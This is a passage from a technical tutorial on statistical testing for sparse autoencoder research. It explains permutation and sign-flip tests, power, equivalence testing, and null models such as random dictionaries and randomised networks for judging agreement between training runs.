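The test can also produce a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a trial value from all of B's scores, repeats the test, and keeps every trial value that the test does not reject at the 5% level. For these data the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.020, which matches Welch's interval to three decimals. This method assumes that the distributions of A and B have the same shape and differ only by a shift up or down.

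The permutation test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the observations stays the same when we rearrange them (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). Independent runs of one recipe satisfy this assumption. Scores that are all equally correlated with one another also satisfy it, which helps here because all ten runs share one set of test documents.

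Exchangeability fails when the runs labeled A and B differ in something other than the recipe. Suppose A's scores come from the best five of eight runs, while B's come from the only five trained. A small *p*-value could then reflect the selection. Counting several snapshots of one run as separate scores also breaks the assumption, so the researcher should average them and shuffle whole runs.

### Random shuffles and the added one

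Listing every split is easy for five runs per recipe and feasible for ten, which allow 184,756 splits. For larger studies, researchers usually draw a random sample of shuffles. If $b$ of $m$ random shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why we add one to both counts. Under the null hypothesis, the actual labelling is another shuffle, so it belongs in both counts, and its difference is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$. When we list all 252 splits, the actual labelling is already among them, so we add nothing.

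Many programs report $b/m$ instead, which can be zero. With 20 shuffles, a test that rejects whenever $b/m$ is at most 0.05 has a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, close enough for a single test. But zeros are a serious problem when a researcher runs thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 30,000 genes with no real differences, tested with 1,000 shuffles each, would yield about 30 *p*-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would yield about 16.

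Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that using only "balanced" shuffles produces too many false positives. Balanced shuffles put equal numbers of A's and B's runs in each new group, to keep a real difference between the recipes from affecting the shuffled results. But the proof that random shuffles give a valid test requires the full set of allowed shuffles to be a *group* in the mathematical sense, and the balanced shuffles are not one. To be a group, the set must include leaving the data alone, a shuffle that undoes each shuffle in the set, and a single shuffle equivalent to any two in a row.

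### The smallest *p*-value a design allows

With few runs, a permutation test cannot give a small *p*-value however large the difference is. If every run of B beats every run of A, only the actual split and its mirror image are as extreme, so for $n$ runs per recipe the smallest two-sided *p*-value is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

| Runs per recipe | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided *p* | Smallest two-sided *p* if the runs are paired |
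|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Fisher introduced the idea in 1935 with an experiment that has the same 70 possible splits as the second row. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) recounts that a colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented them in random order. Someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly. Fisher's test was one-sided, but a researcher who would have reported a lead for either recipe has to double that probability to 1 in 35.

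With three runs per recipe, a permutation test can never reach the 5% level. With four, a difference is significant only if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other, since the next possible *p*-value is 4/70, or 0.057. Drawing a million random shuffles does not lower these limits, because the shuffles repeat the same few splits.

A *t*-test has no such limit and can give *p* = 0.001 with three runs per recipe, because it assumes that scores are normally distributed. That assumption extends far into the tails, where three runs provide no evidence. Researchers with only three runs per recipe have to rely on it or do without a test at the 5% level.

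### Paired runs and sign flips

If each run of A has a partner in B with the same initial weights and batch order, the test should swap labels only within pairs, rather than shuffle all ten runs freely. Exchanging the third run of A with the fifth run of B would break up two pairs and change the joint distribution of the data. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The researcher therefore computes the mean of the $n$ differences under all $2^n$ combinations of signs and finds the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

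If the invented scores were such pairs, matched in ascending order, all five differences would favour B. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only the actual one and its complete reversal give a mean this far from zero, so *p* is 2/32, or 0.0625, the smallest value possible with five pairs. The paired *t*-test gives *p* = 0.0001 for the same differences because it also depends on how close together they are. A sixth pair in favour of B would lower the sign-flip test's *p* to 0.031.

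As with the bootstrap, pairing is valid only if the paired runs share their random inputs. The researcher must also fix the pairs before seeing any scores and use independent seeds for different pairs. The invented runs do not meet all these conditions, so the unpaired result of 0.095 is the right one.

Whether legitimate pairs help depends on how strongly the scores of partners are correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, writes the variance of the paired estimate as

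$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B),$$

where the covariance is between the scores of two runs with the same seed. Sharma trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without a universal basic income, under 22 shared seeds. In one setting, the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairs gave −0.097 to 0.018. The correlations between partners were between 0.68 and 0.99, apparently because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government learned. SAE recipes may have much lower correlations. With five pairs, the larger *t* multiplier means that the paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3. A negative correlation makes pairing counterproductive.

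A test that swaps scores within pairs is exact if the two recipes produce identically distributed scores. If the null hypothesis is only that the mean difference is zero, the differences must also be symmetric around zero, as Winkler and colleagues note. If B's run collapsed in one pair, the differences would have a long tail on one side. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test is still approximately valid in large samples, but five pairs are too few to rely on that result.

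Sign flips also work for comparing two trained SAEs on the same documents, and there are usually enough documents for the test. In the earlier comparison of A's best run with B's worst on 10,000 documents, suppose A's SAE alone is right on 455 documents and B's alone is right on 355. The remaining documents, which both get right or both get wrong, have a difference of zero and don't affect the test. The *p*-value is then the probability that 810 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 455 to 355, which is about 0.0005. This result applies only to these two trained SAEs, not to other runs of A and B. When a document contributes many tokens, all of its differences should change sign together.

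### Equal distributions or equal means

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two recipes produce the same distribution of scores, but most researchers want to know whether the means differ. If the recipes have the same mean but different spreads and different numbers of runs, the test can reject far too often.

The reason is that shuffling hands each recipe's spread to the wrong number of runs. In large samples, the true variance of the difference between the means and the variance among the shuffled differences are approximately

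$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}.$$

If a new recipe has five runs with a standard deviation of 0.012, and an established one has 20 runs with a standard deviation of 0.004, the true standard error of the difference in means is 0.0054, but the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only 0.0032. By the large-sample formula, a test at the 5% level would then find a significant difference about 25% of the time when the true means are equal. If the run counts were swapped, the rate would be below 5%.

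The two variances agree if the recipes have equal spreads or equal numbers of runs, so training the same number of runs for each recipe is the simplest protection. For unequal numbers, Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, recommend *studentising*, which means dividing the difference by its own standard error:

$$\frac{\bar y_B - \bar y_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

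The researcher recalculates the difference and the standard error for every shuffle and compares the ratios. The test remains exact when the distributions are equal, and in large samples it has the correct error rate whenever the means are equal. With five runs each, studentising leaves the *p*-value for A and B at 0.095. In groups of equal size, a split with a larger difference between the means always has a larger ratio, so the ranking of the 252 splits does not change.

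Medians are harder to test because, even with equal numbers of runs, a permutation test of medians is misleading unless the two distributions are equally dense around the median. In one of Chung and Romano's simulations, two normal distributions had the same median but different spreads, so a one-sided test at the 5% level should have rejected 5% of the time. With 401 observations per group, the ordinary test rejected 22.5% of the time and the studentised test 5.3%. With five per group, the rates were 10.8% and 8.0%, so studentising helps much less at the sample sizes common in SAE research.

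### Comparing the stability of two recipes

Shuffling runs between recipes can give a misleading test of whether recipe B's runs agree with each other more than recipe A's do. The test takes the mean agreement score among B's ten pairs of runs, subtracts the mean among A's ten pairs, and shuffles the runs to see how large this difference would be by chance. But most pairs in a typical shuffled group contain one run from each recipe, and the original difference includes no such pairs.

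The null hypothesis is therefore that both recipes' runs come from the same distribution of dictionaries. Two recipes can be equally stable and still violate it, for instance if each reliably learns a different set of latents.

A simple model shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose each run shifts all its agreement scores with runs of the same recipe by a random amount, drawn from the same distribution for both recipes, and every cross-recipe pair has the same low score. The recipes are then equally stable. But the shuffled groups include cross-recipe pairs, whose scores do not vary, so the shuffled differences are too small and the observed difference looks extreme. With five runs per recipe, a test at the 5% level would report a difference in stability roughly a third of the time.

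Comparing jackknife estimates of each recipe's mean agreement avoids this problem. An exact test is also possible with more runs. Before seeing the results, the researcher divides each recipe's runs into pairs that share no runs, and keeps one agreement score per pair. These scores are independent, and shuffling them involves no cross-recipe pairs. Five runs per recipe give only two scores each and a smallest possible *p*-value of 0.33, while eight runs give four scores and a minimum of 0.029. The test discards most of the pairs, but its null hypothesis, that agreement has the same distribution in both recipes, is much closer to the claim. Chung and Romano report that studentising can be extended to statistics built from pairs of observations, although its justification again requires large samples.

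Shuffling whole runs is the right way to test a different claim, that changing the recipe alters the dictionary more than changing the seed does. The statistic is the mean agreement between runs with the same recipe minus the mean agreement between runs with different recipes. If the recipe has no effect on what the SAE learns, all ten runs are exchangeable and the test is exact.

### Thirteen runs per recipe: the variational SAE study

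*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) uses permutation tests over training runs throughout. In a variational SAE, each latent's activation is drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the encoder computes. This noise was meant to push the dictionary towards more general features. Baker and Li first fixed the variance, which in the existing code also turns off the random draws. In theory, this leaves an ordinary TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared activations. To check whether the two behave alike, they trained both on a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and, for most comparisons, 13 runs of each method.

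They chose 13 runs per recipe to make very small *p*-values possible. They report results in *sigmas*, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal variable has the same two-sided *p*-value. Five sigma corresponds to *p* = 0.00000057. The smallest possible *p*-value is 0.00000074 with 12 runs per recipe, which is slightly too large for five sigma, and 0.00000019 with 13. They drew four million random shuffles for each test, so the smallest *p*-value they could get was 1/4,000,001, or 5.16 sigma.

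The first comparison showed an enormous difference. Baker and Li then matched the two recipes one implementation detail at a time:

| Details matched so far | Gap in explained variance, in standard deviations between runs |
|---|---|
| None of the five | 51 |
| Gradual introduction of the penalty, and form of the bias | 5.7 |
| Also the initial scale of the decoder | 16.5 |
| Also a projection of the decoder's gradient | 3.8 |
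| Also the distribution of the initial decoder weights | 0.3 |

The last gap had a *p*-value of 0.39, and the other three metrics showed no significant difference. The remaining five details were therefore enough to explain the whole difference between the two recipes, and none of them was related to the idea of a variational SAE. Matching one detail, the decoder's scale, nearly tripled the gap.

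Baker and Li also tested each detail with *one-factor contrasts*, which compare two recipes that differ only in that detail. Each detail changed at least one metric by 7.3 standard deviations or more. Some effects depended on the rest of the recipe. The gradient projection changed explained variance by 14.3 standard deviations with the penalty, but had no detectable effect in a TopK SAE without the penalty.

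This matters for any comparison of SAEs from two codebases. A permutation test can show a difference between the labeled groups, but the SAEs labeled "variational" also differed in five other ways. If Baker and Li had stopped at the first comparison, they could have reported an overwhelming effect of the variational method, even with plenty of runs and a correct test.

The number of standard deviations is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Explained variance varied by only about 0.001 across seeds, so the gap of 16.5 standard deviations was a modest difference, between 0.828 and 0.846. It was larger than all four million shuffled differences, so it received the smallest possible *p*-value. Turning on the random draws had a far more important effect, lowering explained variance from 0.900 to 0.329, but no test of this design could give it a smaller *p*-value.

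### How many runs detect a given difference

A result like 0.095 for A and B can mean that the recipes are equally good or that five runs are too few. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. With a standard deviation between runs of 0.007, close to the invented data, a two-sided *t*-test at the 5% level needs these true differences:

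| Runs per recipe | True difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.006 |

If B's true lead is 0.009, it would be significant in only about 43% of studies with five runs per recipe. Raising that to 80% takes ten runs per recipe. Beyond that, halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many runs. Permutation tests have similar power with five or more runs per recipe, but with three they can never reach significance at the 5% level.

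A minimum reliable difference is smaller than the true difference a study can reliably detect. Chanin's threshold for two single evaluations, about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, protects against false positives, but a true difference of that size would exceed it only a little more than half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations.

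Low power also distorts significant results. With five runs per recipe and a standard deviation of 0.007, a difference has to be at least about 0.010 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.009, nearly every significant study will overstate it. If the true lead is much smaller, a significant difference may even have the wrong sign.

The table depends on a standard deviation that researchers seldom know. The pooled estimate of 0.0072 from the invented scores has a 95% interval of 0.0049 to 0.0138. Detecting a lead of 0.009 with 80% power would take six runs per recipe if the true value were at the lower end of that interval, and 38 if it were at the upper end. The standard deviation from a small pilot study is more often too low than too high, so a plan based on it tends to include too few runs. It is safer to plan for a value towards the upper end or to use the spread from earlier studies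 of similar SAEs.

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same problem earlier. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on a simulated running task with five seeds each. Welch's test gave *p* = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval ran from 259 to 1,564 points, excluding zero, although the two algorithms had the same true performance. A test at the 5% level makes this error in one of twenty such comparisons on average, even when all its assumptions hold. Colas and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, looked like runs of two different algorithms.

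A permutation test can correct for a statistic's bias and still need more data. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a 1985 study of whether basketball players are more likely to score after a streak of successes. Each player took 100 shots, and the researchers found no such "hot hand", but their statistic was biased against finding one. Shuffling the order of each player's shots corrects for this, because the statistic has the same bias on the shuffled sequences. Later researchers who did this reported evidence of a hot hand, but it came entirely from one player. Without him the data were inconclusive, because 100 shots per player were too few to detect a plausible effect.

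### Showing that two recipes are equally good

Sometimes a researcher hopes to find no difference, for example because a cheaper recipe would then be good enough. A *p*-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call reading it that way one of the most widespread mistakes in science, and recommend *equivalence testing* instead. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out any larger difference.

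The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas for a margin $\Delta$:

$$t_L = \frac{(\bar y_B - \bar y_A) + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(\bar y_B - \bar y_A) - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The first test checks whether B could be worse than A by $\Delta$ or more, and the second checks whether B could be better by that much. The recipes count as equivalent only if both tests reject. With a margin of 0.01, $t_L$ is 0.019/0.0046 = 4.2 and its *p*-value is 0.002, so B is not worse by a percentage point. But $t_U$ is −0.001/0.0046 = −0.2, with a *p*-value of 0.42, so B could easily be better by more than a percentage point.

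A confidence interval leads to the same decision, because two one-sided tests at the 5% level both reject exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For B's lead, Welch's 90% interval is about 0.0005 to 0.0175, which extends well beyond 0.01. This interval excludes zero, but that corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is valid only if we had decided in advance to look only for a lead by B. The 95% interval includes zero. The data therefore show neither a difference at the 5% level nor equivalence, a result Lakens calls undetermined.

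With a margin of 0.02, the same data would count as equivalent, so the researcher has to justify the margin before seeing the scores. Tomek and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest difference that would change a decision. For a cheaper SAE recipe, this could be the loss of probing accuracy at which users would choose the more expensive one. Lakens proposes that researchers without such a basis use the smallest difference their sample can detect. The margin then depends on the budget, so a study with three runs per recipe would treat two percentage points as negligible.

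Equivalence usually takes more runs than people expect. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires approximately

$$n = 17.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per recipe, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma$ at 0.007, a margin of 0.01 takes nine runs and a margin of 0.005 takes 34, and exact calculations add about one more. Five runs would establish equivalence within 0.01 only about a third of the time, even for two identical recipes.

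Baker and Li say that their last comparison is not a formal equivalence test. They argue that the same design had detected every earlier gap, but those gaps were much larger, so detecting them shows little about whether the design would detect a small one. Their published figures support a more direct argument. The difference in explained variance was −0.0003, and with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.001, the 90% interval is roughly −0.001 to 0.0004. If they had set a margin of 0.002 in advance, about a ninth of the gap caused by the decoder's initial scale, they could have concluded that the two recipes reconstruct activations equally well.

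## What an agreement score should be compared with

A confidence interval can show that recipe B's runs agree with each other more than recipe A's do, but not whether either recipe's agreement is high. A mean maximum cosine of 0.3 would be close to chance in a very small network and far above chance in a large one. To interpret the score, a researcher needs to compare it with the same score computed on a *null model*, an artificial object, such as a random dictionary, that lacks the structure being claimed.

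An agreement score should be compared with the score that random directions would get. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but an agreement score uses each latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other dictionary, and the highest of many random cosines is well above zero. The two-dimensional example from the first section is an extreme case. Its three latents had a mean maximum cosine of 0.974 with the other three, but two random sets of three directions would average 6/π², or 0.61.

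Null models differ in what they randomise, and so in the question they answer:

| Null model | What is random | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | All decoder directions | Is agreement higher than geometry alone produces? |
| Shuffled matches | Which latent goes with which | Does the particular pairing matter? |
| Randomised network | The language model's weights | Does the score depend on anything the model learned? |
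| Partly frozen SAE | Some of the SAE's weights | Does the score depend on what the SAE learned? |
| Retraining | Only the seed | Is a change larger than retraining alone produces? |

### The best cosine among random directions

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a standard bound on the probability that it reaches a value $t$:

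$$P(\cos \ge t) \le e^{-dt^2/2}.$$

Among $F$ random directions, the expected number with a cosine of at least $t$ is therefore at most $F e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best cosine lies near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to one. Setting it equal to one and solving for $t$ gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

The approximation is slightly high because it starts from an upper bound. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents:

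| Dimensions | Approximate formula | More exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 768 (GPT-2) | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2,304 (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.092 | 0.083 |

The dictionary size matters much less than the number of dimensions, because it enters only through its logarithm.

The formula applies to nearest-neighbour matching. One-to-one matching lowers the random value because latents cannot share a partner, while taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, raises it. The safest approach is to generate two random dictionaries of the right size and compute the same score on them, as *PhysSAE* does for one-to-one matching. For a shared fraction with a cutoff of 0.7, the random value is practically zero in all three rows of the table, so exceeding it is only weak evidence of agreement.

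Uniformly random directions can also set too low a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two dictionaries may agree partly because both follow this uneven spread. If 16,384 random directions all lay in the same 50 dimensions of GPT-2's 768, their average best cosine would be about 0.53 instead of 0.14. A stricter null model draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues do this for some of their baselines.

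### Good reconstruction with random-level agreement

Comparing an agreement score with that of a random dictionary can show that training has barely started to produce reproducible latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that with limited training, reconstruction can look converged while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raises decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and in effects on the model lags behind. The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two listings count as one piece of evidence.

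An agreement score can be significantly above the random value even when the difference is very small. With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine hardly varies between pairs of random dictionaries, so a score 1.5% above the random value would be around twenty standard deviations away from it, although the mean maximum cosine would have risen only from 0.083 to 0.084.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026), a companion study, tracked SAEs as they trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The mean maximum cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. Liu calculated the random value from the distribution of the largest of many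 random cosines, and it was within 0.03% of the value from simulated dictionaries.

On the language model Pythia-410M, agreement levelled off at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. This multiple is higher than 2.44, but Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and a much lower random value, about 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 16,000 latents. Its mean maximum cosine would be only about 0.43 to 0.58. Ratios to the random value are therefore poor for comparing models of different sizes, and researchers should report the score and the random value separately.

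Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason why reconstruction can converge before the dictionary does. They prove that, under several conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data approaches the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. One condition is that all dictionaries minimising the loss contain the same latents, apart from their order. Reconstruction can converge even when this condition doesn't hold.

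Training longer may not close the gap. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active far more often than others. All four SAE architectures they tried explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequently active.

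Scoring higher than a random dictionary does not prove that the latents were learned either. When Liu reset dead latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure. Runs that start from the same decoder directions would also score higher than a random dictionary without learning anything, as happened with the archetypal SAEs. Computing the agreement score before the first training step is a simple check.

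### Shuffled matches

Shuffling keeps both trained dictionaries and changes only which latents are paired. Li applied it to the deletion test from the first section, which a pair passes if deleting either latent changes the vision model's output in nearly the same way. In each of three settings, Li took 128 latents and their matches in four other SAEs, which gave 512 pairs. Li then paired each latent with the match of another sampled latent, in three different shuffles.

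| Vision model and layer | Matched pairs that passed, of 512 | Shuffled pairs that passed, of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 54 | 0 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 230 | 0 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 356 | 0 |

None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. Li added this control after seeing the main results but scored it on images not used to train the SAEs. With only three shuffles, a permutation test on the number of passes cannot give a *p*-value below 1/4, so the evidence is the size of the gap between the real and shuffled pass counts.

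That gap shows that the pairing matters, but not that most matches are good. In the first setting, 458 of the 512 matched pairs also failed. Shuffled pairs are a weak baseline too, because their latents usually respond to unrelated things. Comparing each latent's match with its second-best match would be a harder test.

Li used two other null models. The first paired trained latents with their matches in an SAE with random decoder directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. The second, used in two of the settings, used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

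Some pairs with high cosines still failed the deletion test. In a larger sample from DINOv2's layer 6, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, compared with about 0.13 for the best random cosine, but 208 of those pairs failed.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, shuffled pairs to compare SAEs on different language models. They matched latents by activation correlation and then asked whether the decoder directions of matched latents have a similar arrangement in both models. They used two measures:

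- *SVCCA* looks for combinations of coordinates in each model that correlate across the matched latents, and averages the best correlations.
- *RSA* computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances.

Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The RSA score is more than 400 times its shuffled average, but it is still a weak correlation, because the ranking of distances in one model accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other's ranking.

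Before shuffling the pairs, Lan and colleagues removed those that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, those without a shared keyword among their top tokens, and those in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, so the comparison applies only to latents that already looked alike.

They also compared groups of latents about one topic, using 1,000 shuffles within each group. These are four of the groups for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B:

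| Topic | Pairs | *p* | SVCCA | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | below 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 36 | below 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Countries have a higher score than nature, but only nature's score is significant. With fewer pairs, SVCCA is more likely to find highly correlated combinations by chance, so the shuffled scores tend to have a higher mean and a wider spread.

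The country latents did pass a second test, which compared them with random sets of the same number of latents, so they are more alike across the two models than arbitrary sets are. But the data do not show that the specific pairing of country latents matters, and 21 pairs may be too few to detect such an effect.

### Randomised networks and partly frozen SAEs

Researchers often validate latents by their interpretability or probing scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores require a trained language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the main copies, each weight matrix contained Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the original matrix.

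They then scored 100 latents from each SAE by automatic interpretation. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped on the largest Pythia model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower on the smallest. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding (its input vector) with new noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell close to chance.

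The score thus depends on tokens having consistent embeddings, but much less on learned weights. One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has new directions but the same sparse coefficients. An SAE could then find a latent for a single word in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

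Reconstruction is also a poor way to distinguish trained models from randomized ones. Lan and colleagues found an average explained variance of 0.75 for SAEs on Pythia-70M and 0.71 for SAEs on a version with random weights but intact embeddings.

The trained and randomised models did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the randomised models they stayed specific to one or a few. The researchers' result is that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that an SAE on a trained model has found anything beyond what random weights produce. They do not claim that such SAEs find nothing more.

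Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead stopped part of the SAE from learning. Their baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The last two comparisons use different baselines. These are the results for one architecture on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

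| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Of the baselines, the one with nearly fixed decoder directions does best on editing, and the one with completely random directions does best on probing.

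The nearly fixed directions are also less random than they sound. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37°. That is enough for a latent to move much closer to a feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within that range of any latent. Among this SAE's 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37° towards the feature raises the cosine to 0.67, just short of the usual cutoff for a match. The encoder can also learn freely. This baseline therefore shows how much an SAE can achieve with small adjustments rather than none.

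In one-sided Welch tests across models, layers and architectures, trained SAEs were significantly better than baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But a significant gap can be small. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, a trained SAE scored 0.512 on editing and an SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.492 (*p* < 0.05). The non-significant comparisons do not show that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally, since each had only three seeds per group.

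An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version criticizes only the evaluation metrics, which is all these experiments support. Fixed random directions cannot produce high agreement between seeds, for example, because when each run fixes its own random directions, the runs agree only as much as random dictionaries do.

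### Retraining nulls

Researchers also use SAEs to study how fine-tuning changes a language model. They may train an SAE on the original model, continue training it on each fine-tuned checkpoint, and measure how far its latents move. Some of that movement would occur even if the language model had not changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper, isolates this movement by continuing to train the SAE on activations from the original model. The release includes 11 to 13 such retrained SAEs for each of four layers. They measure variation in SAE training but not in fine-tuning, because every sequence of SAEs trained on fine-tuned models uses the same checkpoints.

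Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, examined variation from fine-tuning by keeping the SAEs fixed and fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B with different seeds. For each model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between co-active latents in two layers. They defined the distance between two models as one minus the overlap of their lists (links in both, divided by links in either).

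The comparison covered three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers, DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO uses reinforcement learning. The supervised and DPO runs below each had 29 training steps.

| Fine-tuning | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Runs farther from the original than any two reruns are from each other |
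|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.0344 to 0.0381 | 0.0571 to 0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO | 0.0303 to 0.0334 | 0.0317 to 0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.0354 to 0.0394 | 0.0338 to 0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Two supervised reruns differ from each other more than half as much as either differs from the original model, which a single run could not have shown. Even so, the supervised runs moved clearly farther from the original than variation between reruns explains. The comparison did not detect a change from GRPO, but the GRPO runs could still all share one no larger than the distance between them.

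Chen and colleagues warn against "borrowed-null substitution", in which a researcher judges one kind of fine-tuning against reruns of another. The largest DPO distance, 0.0356, is outside the range of DPO's own reruns but inside the range of the supervised reruns, so using the supervised range would reverse the conclusion. The main result for supervised fine-tuning holds whichever range is used, because it exceeds all three.

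A null from the right recipe can still mislead if the researcher computes it on different hardware. Recomputing a list of links on another type of GPU changed the list about as much as a rerun did. Chen and colleagues first mixed GPU types and found that the number of DPO runs outside their range rose from zero to two to four as training got longer. When they used a single type, the numbers were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim of a trend.

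The number of reruns limits how strong the evidence can be, as in a permutation test. If the original model were statistically just another rerun, the probability that it would be farther from all $k$ reruns than any two of them are from each other would be at most $1/(k+1)$. With four reruns, this argument therefore can't give a *p*-value below 1/5, however large the distance. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 supervised runs, all of which fell outside the range, lowering the limit to 1/21.

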